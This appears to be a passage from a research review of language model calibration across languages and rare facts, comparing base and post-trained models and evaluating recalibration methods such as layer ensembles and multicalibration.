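A model can look underconfident because it gives some probability to tokens that aren't answer options. Suppose a model gives 36% to the letter A, 8% to each of the other three letters, and the remaining 40% to other tokens, such as a space or the first word of a sentence. Its confidence in A is 36% over the whole vocabulary, but 60% over the four letters. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is underconfident by 24 points on the first measure and perfectly calibrated on the second. LLaMA3's underconfidence in Japanese could partly reflect uncertainty about how to format an answer. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters would test this.

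#### Does calibration get worse with less text?

*Beyond the Final Layer* concludes that calibration is associated with how much text a language has. On Belebele, LLaMA3's Brier scores were lower (better) for languages with a larger share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a rank correlation of −0.59. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which is higher in those languages. LLaMA3's ECEs on Belebele, which don't have the inconsistencies described above, show a different pattern:

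| Language | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0% |
| German | 86.8% | 13.4% |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 29.9% |
| Tamil | 65.5% | 14.5% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 8.1% |
| Somali | 35.2% | 3.9% |
| Lao | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Yoruba | 31.2% | 4.4% |
| Burmese | 0.8% | 72.5% |

In Somali, Lao and Yoruba, the model did little better than guessing, but its confidence was correspondingly low, so it was about as well calibrated as in English despite understanding far less. Burmese is an extreme exception, along with Khmer, Georgian and Armenian. In Burmese, the model must have been overconfident by about 70 points, but its accuracy of 0.8% again suggests that it mostly wasn't choosing an option letter. These results also concern reading comprehension rather than factual recall.

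#### Open questions reverse the result

The researchers also tested LLaMA3 on MKQA, a set of open-ended questions with human translations. They measured confidence in four ways, including the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. By that measure, the ECE was 13.5% in English, with an accuracy of 52.0%, and 45.3% in Japanese, with an accuracy of 18.4%. Underconfidence can't contribute more than the accuracy to an ECE computed in the standard way. At least 26.9 points of the Japanese ECE must therefore come from overconfidence.

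In Japanese, the same model therefore appears underconfident on multiple-choice questions and overconfident on open-ended ones. Averaging token probabilities can inflate confidence, which may explain part of the contrast. The scoring may also exaggerate it, because an answer counted as right only if it matched a listed answer. A correct name in an unlisted Japanese spelling would have counted as wrong.

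LLaMA3's results on maths problems were more extreme, with an accuracy of 14.0% and an ECE of 73.3% in Bengali. Here the token probabilities cover a whole worked solution, in which many words are easy to predict whether or not the final number is right.

### Confidence from earlier layers

A transformer processes text through many layers and converts the last layer's output into token probabilities. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives that layer's probability for the model's final answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that calibration in English was usually best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3.

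The researchers used this to build the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE). For each language, LACE finds the layers with a lower ECE than the last layer, using 1,000 labelled examples, and averages their probabilities. The answer doesn't change, only the confidence. A simpler version uses one set of layers for all languages. These are the results on MMMLU:

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 Brier | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya Brier | Aya AUROC |
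|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.226 | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.220 | 0.68 |
| One set of layers for all languages | 11.8% | 0.202 | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.205 | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.205 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.215 | 0.67 |

LLaMA3's earlier layers separated right answers from wrong ones better than its last layer did, and also lowered the Brier score. LLaMA-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with LACE raising AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79.

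For Aya, the AUROC hardly changed, and isotonic regression on the last layer gave a lower Brier score than LACE alone. Most of Aya's improvement seems to come from lowering its confidence overall. The comparison also favours LACE, because the researchers fitted its isotonic curves separately for each language but used a single curve for all languages on the last layer. Fitting a separate curve for each language on the last layer would show how much the earlier layers add.

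The researchers suggest that training focused on English adapts the last layer to English at the expense of other languages. Their results are consistent with this, but another explanation is that the last layer might shift probability from option letters to other tokens when the prompt isn't in English. LACE also needs labelled examples, which are scarcest in low-resource languages. With 500 examples it chose nearly the same layers as with 1,000, but with 100 the overlap was only about half.

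### Confidence expressed in words

Most users never see a model's token probabilities and rely on its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three post-trained models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, labelled each phrase as weak, moderate or strong.

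Strong phrases were meant to express near-certainty. On average across the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama models' strongly worded answers were no more accurate than their weakly worded ones.

Strongly worded answers were wrong more often in every other language than in English. For GPT-4o, 11% of them were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of this difference comes from overall accuracy, which was 81% in English and 76% in Mandarin. GPT-4o also used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English, so its strongly worded Mandarin answers probably included more doubtful ones.

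GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, using weak phrases in 59% of its answers. That broadly matches how Japanese speakers write, so a count of hedges reflects a language's conventions as much as a model's uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues also found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, so more hedging doesn't necessarily protect users from wrong answers. All five languages in the study are well resourced, so it doesn't show how models word their answers in languages such as Swahili or Tamil.

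### Three possible causes

A model could be miscalibrated in Tamil because it was trained on little Tamil text, because the question is about something documented mainly in Tamil, or because translation changed the question. These causes need different remedies, and most tests mix at least two of them.

#### Translation

Du and colleagues tested the effect of translation directly, using questions from Belebele and from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They gave all 25 decision models the English original, the existing human translation and a new translation by GPT-6 Astra. The models did better on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

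| Test | English | Human translation | GPT-6 Astra translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Overconfidence usually also shrank where it had been large. It fell from 3.9 points with the human translation to 0.6 with the machine translation on Belebele in Tamil, and from 8.2 points to 2.4 on XNLI in Vietnamese.

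Du and colleagues conclude that machine-translated tests understate the problem. They suggest that machine translations are easier for these models because they stay close to the English wording. If so, a developer who has a language model translate an English test could find good calibration that doesn't hold for text written by people.

That conclusion treats the human translations as the standard. Human translators also make mistakes, and a mistranslated question can make the expected answer wrong. A model that sensibly answers the question as written then looks inaccurate and overconfident. No speaker of these languages checked the machine translations, and the researchers didn't check whether the XNLI labels still held after translation. The true gap could lie between the two results.

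Translation also distorts comparisons between languages. In the main test, accuracy on safety questions fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. People had translated the Swahili toxicity questions, while GPT-6 Astra had translated the Tamil ones, so the difference may have little to do with the languages. Across all tasks, overconfidence grew by 1.9 points on human translations and didn't grow on the researchers' own machine translations.

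#### Less text in the language

In Tamil, decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy, and their overconfidence grew by 5.3 points. Those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points of accuracy, and their overconfidence grew by 1.5 points. In German, neither group lost as much as 2 points of accuracy. Both groups answered the same Tamil questions, so translation can't explain the difference between them. Something in how developers trained the underlying models must account for it.

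The amount of Tamil training text is a plausible explanation, though the study doesn't measure it. The fine-tuning results give this some support. Replacing 2,000 of 24,000 English fine-tuning examples with Tamil ones reduced Qwen3.8's loss of accuracy in Tamil from 19.6 points to 13.9. With 8,000 Tamil examples, the loss was 11.9 points. Gemma 4, which had lost little to begin with, didn't improve.

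In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Qwen2.5's average ECE was 5.5 points higher outside English than in English, while Qwen3's was 1.6 points higher. Qwen3's pretraining data covered 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. Wider language coverage may not be the only reason for the smaller gap, because Qwen3 also trained on twice as many tokens in total.

Even where less text is the cause, the facts may not be rare. MMLU questions cover subjects that English texts discuss at length. A model that answers one correctly in English and incorrectly in Tamil may have learned the fact but fail to recall it when asked in Tamil.

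#### Facts documented only in that language

For long-tail knowledge, the most relevant questions are about subjects rarely written about outside the local language, such as a regional politician or a village festival. Parallel tests usually start from English questions, so they mostly leave these out. Models might even answer these questions better in the low-resource language than in English, because the texts that document such subjects use local names and spellings.

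Du and colleagues included exams from particular countries, but left them out of the comparison with English because the exams' difficulty varies by language. Across all 14 languages, the models' ECE was 10.2% on these exams and 9.7% on general subject knowledge, with about 80% accuracy on both. This doesn't suggest that models are much worse calibrated on local questions. But it is weak evidence about rare local facts, because national exams also cover ordinary school subjects and the "local" exam for English was MMLU itself.

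A better test would include questions about both local and widely documented facts, each in the local language and in English, with native speakers checking every version. If models were overconfident about local facts in both languages, the more likely cause would be the rarity of the facts. If they were overconfident about both kinds of fact but only in the local language, the more likely cause would be the language. The YAGO study covers only part of this design, because its questions about Indian and Chinese people were in English and not in Hindi or Chinese.

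## How much of the error is there before post-training?

Base models are well calibrated in most tests that average over many questions, and post-training usually makes them more overconfident. But in languages with little training text, the base model already has some of the error. For rare facts, it is unclear how much of the error comes from each stage, because the studies that grouped questions by popularity mostly tested post-trained models, and the studies of large base models didn't group them this way.

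### The same models before and after tuning

Huang, Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned three base models on each of three sets of instructions and responses (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu 3) in high-resource languages. They tested the models on translated exam questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). To measure confidence, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option and scaled these values to add up to 1.

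The table gives the ECE on GlobalMMLU in percent, averaged over the languages. The figures in brackets are for tuning with label smoothing, explained below.

| Model | Before tuning | Alpaca | OpenHermes | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.1 | 24.2 (17.0) | 31.7 (4.4) | 18.5 (4.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 19.2 (15.9) | 5.3 (4.3) | 6.6 (4.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 16.2 (13.1) | 7.1 (3.2) | 7.3 (3.8) |

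Ordinary tuning raised the ECE in all nine cases, while accuracy rose by at most 4.6 percentage points. Llama gained less than one point of accuracy from each of the three sets. In Yoruba, which doesn't appear in the tuning data, the reliability diagrams show confidence rising while accuracy stays the same.

Tuning on OpenHermes added 27 points to Gemma's ECE but only about 1 point to Mistral's. So we can infer little from a result for one instruction-tuned model about how much tuning changed another.

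#### Label smoothing

Ordinary fine-tuning treats the next token in the tuning text as the only right one, so the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that token approaches 100%. Label smoothing gives every token a small share of the target:

$$t_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is the next token}] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

Here $t_k$ is the target probability for token $k$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\beta$ is the amount of smoothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the right token is just over 90%, so the model no longer minimizes its loss by becoming almost certain.

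Smoothing at this level lowered the average ECE in all nine cases and never reduced average accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It needed no tuning data in low-resource languages. But when Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral on Alpaca, smoothing raised its ECE in Amharic from 14.4% to 20.4%, and doubling $\beta$ raised it to 32.1%.

#### Base models in different languages

The results for individual languages show how much error there was before tuning. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B on GlobalMMLU, with ordinary tuning:

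| Language | Accuracy before tuning | ECE before tuning | ECE, Alpaca | ECE, OpenHermes | ECE, Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.3% | 2.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Spanish | 52.5% | 2.3% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| German | 51.5% | 2.2% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Arabic | 45.3% | 2.5% | 19.4% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 37.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Amharic | 29.2% | 5.5% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 4.7% |

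The base version of Llama was much less accurate in Bengali than in English but almost as well calibrated. Its calibration was clearly worse in Amharic. The other base models, Mistral and Gemma, had an ECE of about 7% in both Bengali and Amharic, compared with 2.2% for Mistral and 3.2% for Gemma in English. Each language has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain these differences.

Underconfidence can't explain most of Mistral's calibration error in Amharic. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, and Mistral got 25.6% of the questions right, so its mean confidence was at most 0.6 points below its accuracy.

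In these figures, ECE rose more in English than in Amharic after tuning for all nine combinations of model and tuning set, and in two of them it fell slightly in Amharic. The results therefore don't support the idea that tuning does the most damage in low-resource languages. Llama's error in Amharic was about as large before tuning on OpenHermes or Tulu 3 as after it, while its error in English was only about a quarter as large before tuning as after.

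A low ECE in Amharic isn't very useful, though, because these models barely did better than guessing. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about confidence in factual statements. All the methods it compared were weak at telling true statements from false ones in lower-resource languages, which makes good calibration there less valuable. The questions are also translated from MMLU, so this comparison is more about rare languages than rare facts.

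On MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, tuning Mistral on OpenHermes or Tulu 3 lowered its ECE from 15.0% to about 13%, contrary to the general pattern. But the results on this benchmark are harder to use because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Before tuning, Llama's probabilities had an average entropy of 0.391, apparently in bits. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option, and this value implies a mean confidence of at least $2^{-0.391}$, or 76%. Only 19.2% of Llama's answers were right, so its ECE should be at least the difference, 57%, not the reported 14.3%.

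### Base models on open questions

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on open-ended questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. It put five solved examples in each prompt and measured confidence by the agreement between 50 sampled answers.

Base models were well calibrated in nearly all tests where they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering maths problems, they became underconfident. On one set of school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different answer.

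In the same study, the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on instructions were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than instruction tuning does, at least in this family. But the Alpaca results show that instruction tuning alone can badly damage calibration.

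A smaller study of factual recall, *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai et al., 2025), found a similar pattern. The study compared five base models with their chat versions on prompts such as "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". It used token probability as the measure of confidence and calculated overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. The chat version was more overconfident in most comparisons, some of which used models whose stored facts the researchers had edited.

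#### What this suggests about rare facts

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA, which contains many obscure facts. When base models answered directly, calibration had no clear relationship with accuracy, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Small models have learned fewer facts, so if a lack of knowledge generally made base models overconfident, the small ones should have been worse calibrated.

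But each of these results is an average over a whole question set, so it could hide large errors on the rarest facts.

The paper's theory gives some idea of when this should happen. It extends the argument that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. If a base model is 70% confident on some questions but right only 60% of the time, it could do so by reducing the probability of every wording of its favourite answer. For an answer text $z$, the adjusted probability would be:

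$$\tilde{p}(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ expresses the favourite answer} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence in its top answer, and $\tau(c)$ sets how much to raise or lower that confidence. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss on those questions. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

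A model generates one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can predict how likely it is to give each answer. This should be easier for a birthplace than for a long calculation. The idea was tested by training small add-ons to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models on school maths problems. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the base model also tended to be well calibrated.

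Calibration within groups also requires $\tau$ to depend on the group. This is easier when the groups are maths and trivia than when they are common and rare entities in the same trivia set. Ferrando and colleagues' work suggests that base models can partly distinguish known names from unknown ones, but not that they use this distinction to adjust their confidence.

#### The lower limit of sampled confidence

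Measuring confidence by agreement between samples has a drawback on very rare facts. With 50 samples, the most common answer must appear at least once, so the measured confidence can't fall below 2%.

In practice, the lowest measured confidence values are somewhat higher. The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays puts 0.27% on each. Among 50 sampled dates, the most common one will usually appear twice, so measured confidence will be about 4%. This perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by about four points. Taking more samples shrinks this error.

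Pretrained models can appear less well calibrated under other measures. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested models, including BERT and others that learn by filling in missing words, on facts about how entities are related. The models were markedly overconfident by the simplest measure of confidence, but another measure was consistently better calibrated for the same models.

### How fine-tuning treats known and unknown facts

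Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning on data that matched a model's existing knowledge made it overconfident, while fine-tuning on new knowledge improved its calibration. This matters for developers because a model trained on much of the web has already learned a good deal of what is in any ordinary tuning set.

A likely explanation is that training on known examples raises the model's confidence without adding knowledge. Suppose a base model is 80% confident on a kind of question and right 80% of the time. If the tuning set contains only questions that the model already gets right, raising its confidence towards 100% lowers the loss. If the higher confidence carries over to other questions, where the model is still right 80% of the time, it will be overconfident by up to 20 percentage points. Unknown examples counteract this, because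 a confident wrong guess raises the loss.

Wang and colleagues used this finding to design CogCalib, which trains differently on examples the model already knows and those it doesn't. In Llama3-8B, it reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining performance.

Tuning on well-known facts might therefore make a model too confident about rare ones. Confirming this would require testing the tuned model separately on common and rare facts.

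#### Learned guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a finetuned model does when it doesn't know the answer. They started from the base Llama 2 7B model and ranked questions by how badly it did on them. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers per question and counted the wrong ones.

They hypothesize that a model can't easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar tuning examples, so it learns a single "blind guess" that gives the lowest loss over all of them, and falls back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

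To test this, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

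The researchers didn't measure calibration, but we can estimate it. If the right answers to the unfamiliar test questions are spread evenly over the four letters, both models will get about 25% of them right by guessing. The first model would be about 25% confident and therefore well calibrated, while the second would be about 50% confident and therefore overconfident by 25 points. Both came from the same base model, so tuning alone would have caused the difference.

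Tuning can also teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar TriviaQA examples "I don't know", the tuned model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of randomly chosen examples that label, the model declined familiar questions about as often as unfamiliar ones.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" earned 0 instead, it increasingly declined them. Under that second rule, answering pays only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies:

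$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6$$

Whether a model answers a question about a minor cartoonist therefore depends partly on how its developers scored uncertain answers, as well as on what it learned in pretraining.

### Which "base" models are base models?

Papers don't always use "base" to mean a model without post-training. Huang and colleagues and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested pretrained models, and Hasegawa and colleagues compared pretrained models with their released chat versions. But the "untuned bases" in Du and colleagues' study of languages had apparently been instruction-tuned. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's phrase "base models from different families" could mean pretrained models or simply the models to which they applied their method.

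Ni and colleagues found that the link between co-occurrence and confidence was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models, but they tested only the instruction-tuned versions, so the finding may not hold for the base models.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that compares a base model's confidence with exact counts of how often facts appear in its training data, though one may exist. Such a study could use OLMo or Pythia, since the models and their pretraining data are public. Nishida and colleagues have related the accuracy of such models to how often an entity or its name appears in the data, but didn't test calibration.

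*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It searches the training data of OLMo models for the examples that most influenced their stated confidence, on question sets that include PopQA. It covers instruction-tuned models and versions from earlier stages of post-training, but not base models. It also identifies influential examples rather than counting how often a fact appears.

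The missing experiment could use a single type of fact that is hard to guess, such as people's years of birth. Researchers would count how many training documents state each person's year of birth, counting duplicates once. They would choose, say, 1,000 people whose year appears in one document, 1,000 whose year appears in 2 to 9, and so on up to thousands of documents. They would have to choose people by these counts alone, without checking which questions a model gets right.

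To measure the error before post-training, researchers could give the base model a few solved examples, sample 100 answers per question, and report mean confidence minus accuracy for each range. With 1,000 people and an accuracy of 10%, the margin of error on accuracy would be about two percentage points.

Repeating the test with the same prompts after each stage of post-training would show where the error comes from. For example, if the base model were overconfident by 5 points on facts from a single document and the final model by 30, post-training would have added 25 points. Including people who don't appear in the training data would also show whether a large base model is overconfident about them, as Zucchet and colleagues' small models were.

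## Can confidence on rare knowledge be corrected?

A developer can correct a model's confidence on rare facts, but only by identifying the questions about those facts and labelling a few hundred answers for each group of questions. Several methods correct confidence separately for each group. Most of their improvement comes from reducing general overconfidence, which a single correction for all questions also does. The main tests of these methods grouped questions by topic or similarity rather than by rarity. These corrections don't add knowledge, so it is often better for the model to decline to answer or look the fact up.

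### Why one correction isn't enough

A single correction curve adjusts all answers with the same confidence by the same amount. In the example with 900 common and 100 rare questions, lowering the model's confidence from 70% to 25% would correct it on the rare questions but make it underconfident by 50 points on the common ones, which it gets right 75% of the time. Temperature scaling has the same limit and is less flexible, because it sets the whole curve with one number.

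A single curve does help when the model errs in the same direction on common and rare questions. Suppose the model were 90% confident in all 1,000 answers. Lowering its confidence to 70% would cut its overconfidence on rare questions from 65 points to 45, and turn 15 points of overconfidence on common questions into 5 points of underconfidence. A single curve can look successful and still leave a large error on rare questions.

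### QA-calibration

Manggala and colleagues correct confidence within groups of similar questions and answers. A small language model, DistilBERT, converts each question and its answer into a list of 768 numbers, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A kd-tree then divides the pairs into groups by splitting them on one of these numbers at a time. Within each group, the method sorts labelled answers by confidence into bins of equal size. It then sets a new answer's confidence to the accuracy of the labelled answers in its bin.

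The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, confidence differs from accuracy in every bin of every group by at most:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/b\alpha)}{2(b-1)}} + \nu$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled answers, $b$ is the smallest number in any bin, and $\nu$ is the most that label errors can shift the measured accuracy. With 5,000 correctly labelled answers, 400 per bin and $\alpha = 0.01$, the gap is guaranteed to be at most about 10 points. But 5,000 answers fill only 12 such bins, which have to cover all the groups.

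A second version first fits a logistic curve to each group and pulls the curves of small groups towards the overall curve, which makes their estimates more stable. But it may correct a small group of rare facts too little, since the overall curve mostly reflects common facts.

Manggala and colleagues asked Mistral and Gemma, presumably in instruction-tuned versions, to state their confidence on several question sets. The table gives the calibration error within groups on MMLU, for one of the two prompts they tried:

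| Correction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Bins, same for all questions | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Logistic curve, same for all questions | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Bins within each group | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| One logistic curve, then bins within each group | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Logistic curve for each group, then bins within each group | 0.149 | 0.151 |

The last two rows are very close. The version with one logistic curve uses the groups only to average that curve's output within bins, so it doesn't learn that one group is more overconfident than another. Most of its advantage over the plain logistic curve must therefore come from something else. For example, averaging leaves fewer distinct confidence levels, which may lower the measured error.

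### Few-shot recalibration

A developer may not have labelled answers for every group of questions that users ask. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a second model to predict the confidence correction for a new group from 20 of its questions, without their answers.

They built 20,000 artificial groups of questions by mixing subjects in different proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They had labels for these questions, so they could calculate how accurate the original model was above each level of confidence. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to read 20 questions from a group and predict this accuracy at ten confidence levels. The training penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because trusting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

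The models whose confidence they corrected were LLaMA-65B, a base model, and PaLM 2-Large, apparently also without instruction tuning. All the questions were multiple-choice, from MMLU and XNLI. The average ECE over 2,000 new mixtures was:

| Correction | PaLM 2, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all groups | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
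| Temperature from 20 labelled answers in the group | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| The group's true curve | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Choosing a temperature from 20 labelled answers made calibration worse, because 20 were too few. The trained model did better with 20 unlabelled questions because it had learned from thousands of other groups which kinds of question were difficult for the original model. But a large part of the error remained.

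Li and colleagues also used the predicted curves to choose a threshold above which at least 90% of answers should be right. For PaLM 2 on MMLU, the threshold met that target for 85% of groups, compared with 64% when they used one curve for all groups. The stricter thresholds kept 80% of the right answers instead of 88%.

To correct confidence on rare facts, the method would have to recognise from the questions alone that their subjects are obscure, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it can. The method also predicts one curve for each batch, so if someone asks about 18 famous people and two minor cartoonists, all 20 answers get the same correction, and errors can cancel within the batch.

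### Multicalibration

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, adapted a multicalibration algorithm, which allows groups to overlap:

1. Round every confidence score to a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each combination of group and confidence level, multiply its share of the answers by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy.
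3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift its confidence by the gap.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is within the tolerance.

The correction in step 3 can disturb the calibration of another group that shares some of the same answers, so the algorithm has to repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the labelled data, apart from the effect of rounding, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

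The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. For a group $g$ with a share $P(g)$ of the answers, the average squared gap is below:

$$\frac{\alpha}{P(g)}$$

With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.01, a group with 10% of the answers can have a typical gap of almost 32 points. For a group with 1% of the answers, the limit is 100 points, so any gap is allowed.

A smaller tolerance makes the algorithm fit chance patterns in small groups. Detommaso and colleagues therefore changed it to correct wider ranges of confidence, such as everything below 40%, and to stop when the Brier score no longer improves on separate data. It also stops when the next correction would cover too few answers. These changes reduce overfitting but can leave a small group of rare facts uncorrected.

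They formed groups by clustering similar questions, or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics. They tested three instruction-tuned models and one base model, Mistral-7B, and measured confidence by asking whether each answer was true. The average Brier scores over the four models, with clusters as groups, were:

| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA |
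|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.280 |
| One curve for all questions | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 | 0.208 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.225 | 0.197 |

On both sets, the single curve achieved more than 95% of the improved algorithm's reduction in the Brier score. The original algorithm did worse than the single curve.

The Brier score gives little weight to small groups, so errors by topic are more informative. Of the five methods tested, the improved algorithm had the lowest error on 10 of 16 MMLU topics. Binning without groups had the lowest error on four, including political science and religion.

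#### A test on PopQA

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Another language model checked, for example, whether this reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They tested Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, on four question sets. The Brier scores for two of them were:

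| Correction | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.294 |
| One correction for all questions | 0.148 | 0.209 |
| By topic | 0.114 | 0.185 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| By both | 0.109 | 0.163 |

On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure entities, correcting confidence separately for each topic lowered the Brier score by 23% compared with using a single correction for all questions. Detommaso and colleagues found a much smaller gain from grouping. The larger gain may come from separating easy kinds of question, such as which country something is in, from hard ones. Neither set of groups was based on popularity, so the PopQA result doesn't show how much calibration improved for rare entities.

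Confidence corrected by topic can also be wrong for some groups of answers within a topic. After this correction, answers to computer security questions with 70% to 80% confidence looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was only 50% for answers where the model's reasoning included several plausible options, compared with 91% for the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because there were fewer than 100 answers.

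### When a simpler correction is enough

Correcting confidence by group isn't always worth the effort. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on images, text, and tables of personal and financial data. They judged each method by its highest calibration error on any group.

On tabular data, simple neural networks were already about as well calibrated within groups as the algorithms could make them. This broadly fits Błasiok and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem assumes idealised training. On images and text, one of the algorithms reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, while isotonic regression, which ignores groups, reduced it in four.

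Isotonic regression worked better for one model and multicalibration for another. For DistilBERT fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, isotonic regression lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration lowered it to 0.043. For another network that classified product reviews, isotonic regression lowered the worst group's error from 0.094 to 0.078, while multicalibration lowered it to 0.047.

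Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard correction first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. Multicalibration needs more data and computing time, and its results depend heavily on its settings. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the algorithms' repeated rounding of predictions.

These results may be too reassuring for rare facts. Hansen and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each model on the task they tested, with examples from the same groups, and none of the tasks required factual recall. They also left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data. A language model answering questions about minor cartoonists may have been trained on almost no text about them.

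### How many labels does a group need?

Suppose a model's accuracy on a group of rare facts is about 25%, and a developer wants to estimate it to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The number of labelled questions required is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.05^2} \approx 290$$

This is enough to estimate one accuracy for the whole group. To estimate accuracy separately in ten confidence bins, the developer would need about 2,900 questions if accuracy were similar in each bin. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions in either case. Fitting a simple curve takes fewer labels than using separate bins, but the result is wrong if the true relationship between confidence and accuracy has a different shape. Correcting confidence for individual languages seems to take similar numbers of labels, since 50 labelled answers gave no average improvement and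 500 did.

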